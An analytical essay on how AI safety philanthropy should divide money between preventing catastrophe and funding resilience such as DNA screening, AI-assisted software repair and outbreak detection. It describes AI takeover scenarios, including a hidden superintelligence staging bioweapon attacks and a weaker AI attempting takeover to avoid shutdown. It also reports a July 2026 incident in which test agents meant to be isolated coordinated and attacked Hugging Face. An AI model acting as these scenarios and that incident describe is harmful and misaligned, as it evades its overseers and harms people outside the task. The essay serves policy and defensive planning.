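People who want AI safety funds to pay only for preventing catastrophe argue that catastrophe would do the most harm, that few others have a reason to pay to prevent it, that society may not recover from it, and that a fund with one purpose can choose its grants more carefully. Someone can accept one of these arguments and reject the rest, and they don't all support the same limits on funding. Under some of them, a fund could pay for vaccines but not for retraining office workers.

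### The stakes

Society can make up for some of the harm that AI does. A worker who loses a job may find another or receive compensation, and a government that handles one wave of layoffs badly can do better with the next. Extinction can't be repaired, and there would be no second chance to prevent it. A permanent loss of human control would be similar, because people who wanted to correct the mistake would no longer have the power to do so.

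In *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, Krueger (2026) concludes that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct." Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, was answering a survey about how people could become more resilient in the age of AI. He thinks extinction could be more likely than not.

Suppose a retraining scheme would help 1,000 people if humanity survives long enough for them to use their new skills. A 10 per cent chance of extinction before then lowers the expected number to 900, and a 90 per cent chance lowers it to 100. The scheme keeps some of its value unless extinction is close to certain. Anyone who wants to fund only the prevention of catastrophe also has to show that the same money would reduce the chance of extinction by a worthwhile amount.

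The usual calculation multiplies the number of lives at stake by the reduction in the probability of losing them. Berger and Oehlsen, in *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety*, say that the best health programmes for the world's poorest people can save a life for a few thousand dollars. At $5,000 each, a fund with $10 million could save 2,000 lives. The table shows how many lives the same fund could expect to save by reducing the risk of extinction instead. The last column assumes that a trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives.

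| Cut in the probability of extinction | Expected lives saved, counting the 8 billion people alive now | Expected lives saved, counting a trillion future people too |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | About 10 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | About 1 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | About 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 8 | About 1,000 |

In the first two rows, preventing extinction is better than the health programme even if we count only people alive now. If the cut in extinction risk is 1 in 100 million, it is better only if we also count future people, and at 1 in 1 billion it is worse either way. The two options break even at a cut of 1 in 4 million if we count only people alive now, and about 1 in 500 million if we include future people.

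To judge which row is realistic, suppose donors spend $1 billion a year for ten years and lower the chance of extinction from 10 per cent to 9 per cent. That money would fund 1,000 grants of $10 million, so the average grant would cut the risk by 1 in 100,000. If the risk were only 1 per cent and donors removed a tenth of it, the average cut would be 1 in 1 million, which would still save more lives than the health programme. If donors funded the best projects first, later grants would reduce the risk by less than the average. Even so, supporters of the narrow scope don't have to rely on minuscule probabilities or on distant generations.

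*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar result with an economic model. It applies a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, so a benefit a century away counts for about a twentieth as much as the same benefit today. Even with the low risk estimates of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which the model sets at about 1 per cent, an impartial planner would give up at least 10 per cent of all consumption every year to avoid the danger. However, the planner's spending removes the risk completely and also secures the very fast economic growth that the model predicts from advanced AI. A grant can achieve only a small and uncertain reduction in risk, so the model supports spending much more on the problem but does not show that any particular grant will work.

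People who doubt the danger are the most serious opponents of the argument from stakes. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) observes that longtermists, who regard improving the long-term future as a key moral priority, increasingly support their view by pointing to existential risks, and that many name AI as the largest such risk this century. Poverty, global health and climate change become relatively more attractive causes if the case for expecting an AI catastrophe is weak.

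Estimates of the danger vary widely. In *The Problem*, the research leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has worked on the dangers of AI since 2005, put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments act aggressively. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, reviews a book by two of the institute's leading figures and treats the matter as open. Even Luke Muehlhauser, who directs Coefficient Giving's grants on AI governance, accepts in *lukeprog's quick takes* that the evidence for both the risks and the measures against them is unclear.

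A grant could also make things worse. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* describes how Lightcone Infrastructure, an organisation central to the field, closed one of its core programmes because it was unsure whether the programme had done more good than harm, and worried that it had helped to speed up AI. Suppose a project has a 55 per cent chance of lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in 1 million and a 45 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is 1 in 10 million, or 800 present lives, fewer than the health programme would save. A poor retraining scheme wastes money but is unlikely to endanger everyone.

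### Neglect and market failure

Even an enormous problem doesn't need charity if somebody else will pay to solve it. Berger and Oehlsen argue that global catastrophic risks lack "a large natural market or democratic constituency", and give three reasons why companies and governments spend too little on AI safety.

One reason is that safety is a public good, meaning everyone benefits from it, including people who paid nothing. Suppose a safety measure costs an AI company $100 million and prevents $1 billion of expected harm, of which only $20 million would have fallen on the company. The world gains $900 million overall but the company loses $80 million, so it has no commercial reason to adopt the measure.

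Competition adds to the problem, because a company that pauses to test its model may lose customers to one that doesn't. Berger and Oehlsen report that many current and former employees of AI companies feel caught in a race and would prefer to move more slowly. They also say that governments have reacted slowly to AI, which leaves the companies with few rules.

The same thing has happened with other technologies. Chlorofluorocarbons, once common industrial chemicals, damaged the ozone layer. No company or country had an incentive to stop making them on its own, so governments had to intervene.

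Adaptation to disruption has more natural supporters than the prevention of catastrophe does. People who lose their jobs can vote for better unemployment benefits. Employers need staff who can use new tools, unions can bargain over redundancy terms, and insurers save money when their customers avoid losses. Each of them can gain from adaptation without caring about the rest of the world. On this reasoning, a dollar from an AI safety fund does more good where nobody else has a reason to spend.

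Governments may have a reason to pay for resilience and still not do it, though. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan call the American government's record on resilience "underwhelming". Resilience requires legislators, several agencies and many local bodies to work together, whereas a president acting alone can restrict AI companies. Most of their examples of resilience are defences against catastrophe, such as protecting hospitals and power grids from hackers and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Their evidence therefore gives AI safety funds a good reason to consider those defences, but it is little help in predicting whether governments will neglect retraining.

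Given Coefficient Giving's own reasoning about poverty, the argument from neglect is also less convincing against retraining schemes in poor countries than against those in rich ones. Berger and Oehlsen say that the world's poorest people are neglected because they have little money and can't vote in rich countries. An office worker who loses a job to AI in a country without unemployment insurance could be in much the same position.

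Companies have commercial reasons to fund some safety work. A model that leaks customers' data is hard to sell. Berger and Oehlsen note that better safety has been a large part of recent progress in self-driving cars. An accident can also hurt a whole industry. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 set off a public backlash, and American regulators approved no new reactors for construction between then and 2012.

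If a company would have done the same research a few months later, funding it only brings the results forward by those few months. Campos and Schiff give the example of a researcher, Alice, who gets a grant to work on an idea that ten other teams are already studying. Her results may be excellent, but the grant achieves little if the other teams would have found them anyway.

ARM Fund's *The case for independent AI safety funding* replies that companies fund the wrong mixture of research. It says they prefer work that suits their strengths, such as testing large models for dangerous capabilities, and largely neglect subjects such as alignment theory and resistance to deliberate attacks. It also expects companies to play down dangers that threaten their sales, and expects the university and non-profit researchers it wants funded to criticise the companies more freely. The fund made this case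 when the industry's AI Safety Fund was new, so some of the gaps may since have closed. It defends particular projects well, but it doesn't establish that prevention as a whole is neglected.

A field can also stop being neglected as its funding grows. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites an estimate that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concern safety. That share could stay small even if the number of safety papers grew quickly, because the rest of AI research is growing too. Coefficient Giving compared AI safety funding with climate philanthropy, which received about 20 times as much. The comparison leaves out government spending and what AI companies spend on safety, and Coefficient Giving's own AI safety commitments have risen sixfold since.

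The total amount of funding may matter less than who provides it. In October 2025, Coefficient Giving said it could usually point outside donors to AI safety grants that were two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal grants of Good Ventures, its largest funding partner. One reason was that Good Ventures declined certain grants. Another was that policy groups gain credibility from donors who suit their politics or region, so a group that works on European policy benefits from European money. Some good projects could therefore remain short of funds even after a large increase from the same donor. Because these gaps change over time, neglect is a better reason for a fund to review its priorities every year than to write a permanent exclusion into its charter.

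### The limits of recovery

Vaccines, software patches and emergency plans can work against human attackers because attackers and defenders have roughly similar abilities. MIRI argues that these defenses would fail against artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity, including science and war.

MIRI asks readers to imagine a superintelligent AI as, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. Every week would give them about 200 years of thinking time. MIRI accepts that experiments would slow them down, but expects very capable thinkers to find ways to need fewer. It compares people in a conflict with such an AI to an 11th-century army fighting a modern one.

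A hostile superintelligence could also appear harmless while it prepared several attacks, only one of which needed to succeed. If defences had a 90 per cent chance of stopping each attack, they would have only a 35 per cent chance of stopping ten independent attacks. With a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one, they would have a 90 per cent chance of stopping all ten. MIRI's conclusion therefore depends on how dangerous the attacker is, how good defences can become and who has the most capable AI.

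MIRI's reasoning also counts against much of the work that narrow funds support. Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the book's argument that engineers can test their ideas only on AI too weak to kill everyone, yet those ideas must work the first time on AI that could. MIRI doubts that even a well-funded crash programme would solve alignment under these conditions. It wants an international ban on superintelligence and an "off switch" (the legal and technical means to shut down advanced AI projects). A fund that fully accepted this view would put advocacy for a ban ahead of both the university group's alignment research and the public health laboratory's early warning system.

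Buterin makes the most detailed case that defence could work in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In its worse ending, an AI system infects most of humanity with quietly spreading biological weapons in 2030 and then triggers them. Buterin objects that the scenario makes the attacker almost all-powerful while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though medicine has already cured cancer.

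Buterin guesses that cleaner air would cut transmission in a pandemic fourfold, tests with immediate results threefold, and stronger immune defences in the airways 1.5-fold. Together, these measures would cut it 18-fold, near the top of his overall range of 10 to 20. He says this would stop even measles. A person with measles infects roughly 15 others in a population without immunity. An 18-fold reduction would bring that down to about 0.8, so the outbreak would shrink, but a tenfold reduction would leave it at 1.5, and the outbreak would grow.

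Buterin expects software developers to defend against cyberattacks by using AI to find flaws in their code before release. He suggests that people guard against manipulation by using their own AI systems to check what they read. These defences wouldn't have to be perfect, because a high chance of partial failure could deter an AI system from attacking. But they would work only if the hostile AI didn't already control the security forces, couldn't disable every country's defences at once, and hadn't persuaded people that defence was unnecessary. Buterin still supports alignment research and slower progress towards superintelligence.

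Kokotajlo argues that hostile AI would build the defences. In the discussion under his *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), he explains that in the worse ending of the AI 2027 scenario, nobody learns how to make AI loyal to anyone. The most capable systems are all hostile, and they could quietly neglect whichever defence would stop them. Kokotajlo fears that a friendly AI six months behind the leader would lose. He concedes that careful preparation could defeat any particular method of attack, and that slower AI progress than in the scenario would give defenders more time.

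Tom Davidson, another participant, was more hopeful. He thought six months was a small delay compared with the years it takes to build physical infrastructure. He also suggested that human experts and the AI system separately list the 50 most promising defences. If the AI missed an excellent idea that the experts had found, its developers would have a reason to distrust it. Kokotajlo doubted that the developers would ever agree on what such an omission meant.

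Both men accept that defences could help if a trustworthy AI stayed close behind the most capable one, and both expect serious trouble if every leading system were hostile. They disagree mainly about which situation is likely. Nobody can test either forecast because no superintelligence exists.

Defences may also matter before AI reaches that level. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that a weaker AI system might attempt a takeover with poor odds because it expected its developers to shut it down, or because it overestimated its abilities. Ordinary security could stop such an attempt. A commenter on the same essay thought defences would fail against truly superhuman AI but could still provide months or years of greater safety. For a fund focused mainly on loss of control, that time is valuable only if someone uses it to make the next AI systems safer.

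### Focus and donors' intentions

A narrow scope also makes a fund easier to run. A grantmaker can compare an alignment project with a vaccine project by estimating how much each would lower the chance of catastrophe. To compare either with a retraining scheme, she would also have to decide how many saved careers are worth a small cut in the risk of extinction. Her colleagues may be good at judging AI research but know nothing about which retraining courses work. Someone who gave money to prevent human extinction could also reasonably object if the fund spent it on those courses.

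Without a firm boundary, funders would find it hard to refuse any applicant. Schools, hospitals, unions and local newspapers all help society cope with shocks, so almost any social programme can be described as resilience.

Coefficient Giving handles the problem by giving each programme its own purpose, so staff don't have to weigh every grant against every other. Berger and Oehlsen set out separate reasons for funding economic growth, protection from global catastrophe and help for the world's poorest people. Where two purposes conflict, the organisation can set aside a fixed share of the money. For example, its work on improving how scientists do research might also speed up dangerous biology, so it devotes about 20 per cent of that budget to projects that benefit biosecurity.

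Respect for donors doesn't always favour the narrow scope, either. A donor who wanted to help displaced workers would have just as much reason to complain if the money went to alignment research. Coefficient Giving advises more than 20 donors on AI safety and offers to build each a set of grants that fits their interests. Donors need an accurate description of where their money will go, and a broad fund can provide one too.

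Grants within a narrow scope are also hard to compare, because they share a goal but have no common measure of progress towards it. An extinction happens at most once, and if it doesn't happen, nobody can tell which grants prevented it. Campos and Schiff say that funders must therefore rely on indirect signs of success, and that funders disagree widely about strategy. For example, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) granted $30 million to OpenAI. Critics say the grant helped the company accelerate dangerous AI, while defenders say that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere and that the grant bought some influence over its approach to safety. The funder of a retraining scheme can at least count how many students found work and check what they now earn.

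Specialist staff can also share blind spots. Campos and Schiff report the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture". Coefficient Giving admits that it was slow to recognise that more capable AI had made technical safety research more valuable. It also admits that a separate fund had already been paying for some of that research. Several narrow funds with different staff would reduce this problem more than one fund would, but one fund might also reduce it by hiring people from outside the field.

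A narrow definition may also leave out causes of catastrophe. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* puts the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 12 per cent and attributes half of it to causes other than loss of control. It urges Open Philanthropy to do more about nuclear war and engineered pandemics that AI makes more likely. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds AI-enabled autocracy and other political changes that would be hard to reverse. These judgements are rough, but they are a serious objection to a fund that pays only for alignment. A fund open to any project that aims to prevent catastrophe could already include such work, although it would still have to decide how indirect a cause could be.

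### What each argument excludes

Only the argument about the limits of recovery is enough by itself to rule out funding defences against catastrophe, and it applies only to defences against AI far more capable than the defenders. It gives a fund no reason to reject the public health laboratory if the threat is a terrorist who used AI to design a virus.

The argument from stakes supports funding the laboratory as well as the university group, because a system that stops a pandemic from destroying humanity reduces the risk of human extinction, as alignment research does. It rules out funding the training college unless retraining would somehow make a catastrophe less likely.

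Considering which work is neglected leads to a similar conclusion. Much of the benefit of biodefence goes to people in other countries, so no single government has enough reason to pay for it, whereas a rich country has its own reasons to retrain its workers. It is less clear whether cyberdefence is neglected, since a bank can pay to protect itself but a small hospital may not be able to.

The argument from focus is that a fund should pay only for work that serves its chosen purpose. This rules out defences against catastrophe only if the fund limits itself to work on AI systems.

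## Why pay for defences that work after dangerous AI has spread?

Prevention depends on controlling whoever can build or obtain a dangerous AI model. This is practical while only a few large companies can do so, but it gets harder as the technology becomes cheaper. Vaccines, DNA screening and software patches work without anyone knowing who has the model, so they can still reduce harm when thousands of people have it. This is the main argument for funding such defences. Its strength depends on how well they work and whether society can put them in place in time.

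### Why dangerous capabilities spread

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, trace the falling cost of training AI to two trends. Each dollar spent on computer chips buys more calculations, and better training methods need fewer calculations for the same result. They write the relationship as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money a developer spends on computing, f_h converts the money into calculations, and f_a converts the calculations into the model's performance, p. Both conversions improve over time. A developer who spends the same amount every year therefore gets a better model each time, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. A developer who only wants to match an older model can do it for less money, which they call the access effect.

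They report that calculations per dollar on machine learning chips doubled about every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, the number of calculations needed to reach 93 per cent accuracy on a standard image recognition test halved every nine months. Together, these rates would halve the cost of a given level of performance about every six and a half months. If a model that could help design viruses cost $100 million to train and these rates held, training an equally capable model would cost about $2.2 million after three years and about $49,000 after six.

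Image recognition may be a poor guide to other kinds of AI, but the limited evidence on language models shows a similar fall in training costs. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. The two rates above imply a thirteenfold fall over the same period. Bernardi and colleagues cite a 2024 count of 56 models, from 29 organisations, trained with more computing power than GPT-3.

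Many attackers won't need to train a model. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who downloads them can run the model privately. The developer can't recall those copies, and small teams can cheaply remove many of their safeguards. Models can also leak, as Meta's Llama did online a week after the company began sharing it with researchers on request.

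A rule covering every model above a fixed level of danger would therefore apply to more people each year. At first it might cover three companies, then universities and small businesses, and eventually individuals with a good computer at home. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear weapon kept shrinking. Inspectors could begin by watching enrichment plants but would end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

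Toner thinks some controls on AI are still useful. Governments can supervise the most advanced models, because building them takes enormous computing clusters. This helps with tracking progress towards superhuman AI, but it is much less useful against a terrorist, who only needs a model good enough to help with an attack.

The largest developers also keep an advantage as their older capabilities spread. Since the performance effect helps them too, they will usually be the first to discover a dangerous capability, and Pilz and colleagues suggest that they could use their better models for defence. A company might find and repair flaws in widely used software before attackers could exploit them with weaker models. But Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may greatly favour attackers. The advantage also shrinks where performance has a ceiling. If an older model already gives a terrorist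 all the help he needs, a newer model in a public health laboratory may not be enough to counter the threat.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner calls the time between when a capability first appears and when it becomes widely available an adaptation buffer. During this time, governments and companies know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. They might help power companies rework their security, stockpile protective equipment or expand the screening of DNA orders.

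Several groups have estimated the buffer's length by comparing open models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed models, which are available only through the developer. Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability index and estimates that since January 2026 the best open models have lagged the best closed ones by four months on average. For example, the open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the index when it came out in April 2026, while the closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier.

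Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open models lag behind closed ones in cyber skills alone. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* reports that two recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI warned that defenders have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

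Suppose a new closed model can find serious flaws in the software that hospitals use, and the software companies publish repairs for all of them that day. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days to install half the available repairs for flaws that attackers were known to be using, and that about 8 per cent of those flaws were still open after a year. If an open model can find the same flaws four months later, organisations will have installed half the repairs about two months before it appears, but the slowest will still be exposed eight months after it appears, and a seven-month lag would not protect them either.

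The software companies would probably also need some of the same four months to write the repairs. The example suggests that funding help for the slowest hospitals may be worth more than further improving security at organisations that already make repairs quickly.

Vaccines are different because scientists can't finish designing one until they know which virus they are fighting. Regulators authorised the first widely tested Covid-19 vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. In an attack with an unfamiliar virus, that wait would begin at the outbreak, after the buffer had ended. The months before an open model appears are more useful for general preparations such as spare factory capacity, protective masks and cleaner indoor air.

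Estimates of the lag depend on what researchers measure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of whether models can follow photographs of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers are less likely to have seen, and concludes that the gap may be almost twice as large as public tests suggest. If the same correction applied to Epoch's four-month estimate, the lag would be nearly eight months.

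Recent evidence also suggests that a new open model can remain well behind on dangerous skills. In July 2026, Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 before its planned open release. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model performed significantly below the newest models with strong cyber skills. A fund that plans around four months is therefore being cautious, but reasonably so.

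Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the open release of a new capability, and researchers can forecast it before anyone builds it. Trials that measure how much AI helps people with dangerous biology provide such forecasts. If a trial gave three months' warning of a capability that then took four months to spread, defenders would have seven months to prepare. Both measures are prevention or close to it, so money for prevention can make later defences more effective.

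The buffer could also disappear suddenly if someone discovered a technique that made models already in circulation much better at hacking, because nobody could recall those models. Toner does not "particularly like our chances" if AI advances so quickly that several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic and political turmoil. She limits her argument to misuse and is much less hopeful that people could adapt to losing control of machines more capable than themselves.

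### The case for resilience over restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, with people still in control. They reject policies based on estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, because forecasters have no similar past events or precise model to base those estimates on. They prefer policies that would still help, or at least do no harm, if their assumptions proved wrong.

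They mainly criticise nonproliferation, which means limiting how many people can obtain powerful AI. The knowledge needed to build it is already widespread, criminals can ignore licensing rules, and a rich country can easily afford to train its own models. Keeping powerful AI from all of them would take unusual international cooperation and increasingly intrusive surveillance.

They also consider nonproliferation brittle. If a society relies on keeping one model secret, a single leak defeats the plan. If most products run on a few approved models, a flaw in one model exposes all the products that use it, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let computer worms spread in the 2000s. Having only a few approved companies would also leave fewer researchers with the access they need to study AI safety.

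Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four groups. The first protects institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press and fair labour markets. The second builds expertise, for example by hiring technical staff in government. The third covers early warning systems, help for defenders who want to use AI, and other specific protections. They call the first three groups "no regret" policies because these would help however AI develops. The fourth promotes competition and open models, which they admit could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

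A "no regret" policy can still be a poor use of a fund's money if that money would have done more good elsewhere. The list also mixes defences against catastrophe with ways of adapting to disruption. Someone can agree that society should prepare for AI-assisted cyberattacks without agreeing that an AI safety fund should pay for newspapers.

In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that slow adoption by businesses gives little protection against misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to retrain staff or reorganise a company. Their case against restriction therefore depends on whether defenders gain as much from AI as attackers do. They point to cybersecurity, where programs have for years been far better than unaided people at finding software flaws. Anyone could use these programs for free, but they became mainly defensive tools, partly because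 defenders have better access to the systems they are testing.

That history included early internet worms that caused billions of dollars of damage, and teenagers who brought down major shopping sites and search engines. Kapoor and Narayanan think earlier government help might have reduced the harm, and they expect schools, hospitals and small public agencies to face real risks from AI. They also accept that short delays before release could give defenders more time. This brings them close to Toner's view that developers may restrict access for a few months, provided that society uses those months to prepare.

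### The reply from those who expect superhuman AI soon

The AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It expected that within two to ten years AI would begin to improve itself and become capable enough to overcome most of the limits the essay describes. It also expected fast adoption where it mattered most, because AI companies, governments and armed forces wouldn't wait for the most cautious hospitals to adopt it first.

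The group agrees that monitoring and other outside controls are valuable while AI is close to human ability, because they give people time to find better solutions, but it doubts they would keep working later. It borrows a joke from computer security that a good password is enough against an ordinary criminal, but not against Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. Intelligence agencies that face such opponents also check whether their own staff are loyal. Similarly, the group would rather ensure that a superhuman AI has no wish to attack people than rely on defences against it.

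The reply also rejects the idea that an uncertain danger deserves less preparation. In early March 2020, some commentators expected Covid-19 to keep growing exponentially, while others relied on the fact that extreme outcomes are usually rare. Preparing would have made sense even before anyone could be sure who was right.

Much of this reply is about loss of control and repeats the claim that defences fail against superhuman AI. It gives no reason to think that screening DNA orders would fail against a human terrorist. But a short timeline to superhuman AI does change which defences are worth funding. A programme that repairs hospital software within a year could help on either group's forecast, but a twenty-year plan to replace every hospital's computers is much harder to justify if AI will become superhuman in five years.

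The two camps later found that they agreed on more than their readers expected. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay from November 2025, grew partly out of a workshop where some of them looked for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. They agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply. They also agree that if developers built and deployed such systems within a decade, the results would not be normal at all.

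Both camps say nobody has solved alignment and tests often miss misaligned behaviour. They therefore want more alignment research, but also other protections that would work if alignment failed. They oppose giving current AI systems independent control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They support independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also think wider use of AI could help defenders respond to cyberattacks and other threats.

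The *AI 2027* group still disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about what would work against strong AGI. The group considers alignment essential because it expects other controls to fail. Its three members who signed the essay gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The shared list supports funding some prevention and some adaptation, but it doesn't include a way to divide the money between them.

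### Screening DNA orders

DNA companies can stop an attacker who already has a capable AI model by checking orders and customers. Kapoor and Narayanan favour these checks partly because they work whether or not the attacker used AI.

AI can also help attackers get past the checks. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this on computers, without making any of the proteins. The researchers used AI design tools to create more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern and ran the matching DNA sequences through four screening programs. The programs recognised the natural proteins well but missed many of the altered versions.

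The researchers worked with the software's makers on an update. Afterwards, the programs caught an average of about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work like the originals. The test shows that defenders can repair a weakness that AI creates. But nobody made the proteins, so the test can't show how many of the missed versions would have been harmful.

Good screening software is of little use if suppliers don't use it carefully. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led by Kevin Esvelt, reported in 2024 that they had placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and that 36 had sent them. This suggests that screening in practice was much weaker than the software tests imply. It doesn't mean that the 36 companies would have supplied a terrorist, because they were allowed to sell the fragments and a recognised research institution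 may have seemed a trustworthy customer.

A customer refused by one supplier can try another, so protection depends largely on the least careful suppliers. A grant that gives small suppliers free software and pays outsiders to test them with sample orders could improve protection more than one that raises the best program's detection rate from 97 to 98 per cent.

### Repairing software with AI

The American defence research agency DARPA ran a two-year competition for AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted flaws in widely used open-source programs. The seven finalists' systems searched 54 million lines of code. Together they found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers hadn't planted, and produced repairs for 11 of them.

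These results are encouraging, since many public services depend on open-source programs maintained by a few volunteers. But the systems missed some of the planted flaws and failed to repair 11 of those they found, and an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than flaws that experienced programmers have overlooked for years.

The larger problem is often getting organisations to install a fix that already exists. In March 2017, Microsoft published a fix for a flaw in Windows. About two months later, the WannaCry attack used that flaw to lock computers around the world. Britain's National Audit Office (2017) found that the attack disrupted at least 81 of the 236 trusts that run England's hospitals and other NHS services. Officials had warned trusts in March and April to install the fix. They had also inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack,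 and none had passed.

AI might have found the Windows flaw earlier or written the repair faster, but a hospital that didn't install the repair would still have been vulnerable. Attackers can also study a published repair to work out what the flaw was. If AI makes that analysis faster, hospitals will have to install repairs faster to stay as safe as they are now. Funding for AI security tools therefore needs to come with money for staff, replacement equipment and time to take old systems offline.

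### Detecting and responding to incidents

Early detection can limit harm when an attack gets past the other defences. The best evidence comes from natural disease outbreaks, where health officials can compare the speed of their response with a fixed target. One target, 7-1-7, allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to report it and seven days to complete the first steps of a response. Bochner and colleagues (2023) applied it to 41 outbreaks and similar emergencies in five countries in Africa and South America. Health services detected about half of them within seven days, but met all three deadlines in only about a quarter.

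A few days can make a large difference. If cases double every three days, an outbreak that begins with 10 cases reaches about 50 after a week and about 250 after two weeks. A response that starts a week earlier therefore has about a fifth as many patients to find and isolate. The study shows that countries can measure their speed, but it can't show what would happen in a deliberate attack on several cities at once.

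WannaCry exposed weaknesses in the health service's response as well as in its computers. The National Audit Office found that the health department had a plan for cyberattacks but had not tested it with local organisations. During the attack, staff were unsure who was in charge, and some could not use email because their systems were down or they had switched them off as a precaution. The attack stopped spreading after a security researcher outside the health service found a way to disable it. A rehearsal could have revealed the confusion beforehand, though it wouldn't have repaired the computers.

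In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cyber skills of a large group of AI agents when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

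The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI determined only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. Prevention had failed inside one of the richest AI companies. Outside investigators then helped to establish what had happened.

This incident shows why a fund might support investigators who don't work for the developers, or direct contacts that let a company under attack quickly reach every AI developer whose systems might be involved. Founders Pledge's grant to study how American officials detect AI threats addresses part of the same problem. However, a single incident can't show how much harm outside detection prevents, and these agents were not superhuman.

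### Measuring whether society is prepared

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that most resilience measures for AI are largely untested, and the examples above show why. Researchers can plant a flaw or place a sample order to test a defence, but they can't release a virus to find out whether a city is ready. Many of the results also concern single parts of a defence, such as a screening program, rather than a country's ability to use all the parts together.

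Gandhi and colleagues propose to measure that wider ability with their Societal Capacity Assessment Framework. For each danger, it groups indicators under vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity. For a biological attack, vulnerability could include population density and the public's general health. Coping capacity could include medical stockpiles and trained emergency staff, and adaptive capacity could include DNA screening and long-term emergency plans. For cyberattacks, the indicators include how quickly organisations install software patches.

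The researchers tried the method on Australia using public information. The results suggested that Australia might benefit from larger medical stockpiles, better screening of purchases of dangerous biological and chemical materials, and more preparedness training. A funder could use a list like this to look for neglected work. But the researchers had no agreed standard for adequate resilience and no comparable scores for other countries, so they couldn't say whether Australia was well prepared. They found detailed public data on health security but no equally useful index for cybersecurity.

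Some indicators are only loosely related to what they are meant to measure. One suggestion is to estimate how many cybersecurity professionals a country has from how many people there use GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A country with thousands of video game developers could then look better prepared than it is. Gandhi and colleagues describe their choice of indicators as provisional and want future work to justify it.

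A count of stockpiled masks doesn't show whether hospitals can distribute them. Drills would give better evidence, especially if organisers repeated them without warning and published the failures. Before a grant and again a year later, a funder could measure how long it takes to install an urgent repair in 50 hospitals, or what share of suppliers refuse a suspicious order. These results wouldn't show how much the risk of catastrophe had changed, but they would show whether the defence was improving.

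### Is the evidence for prevention any better?

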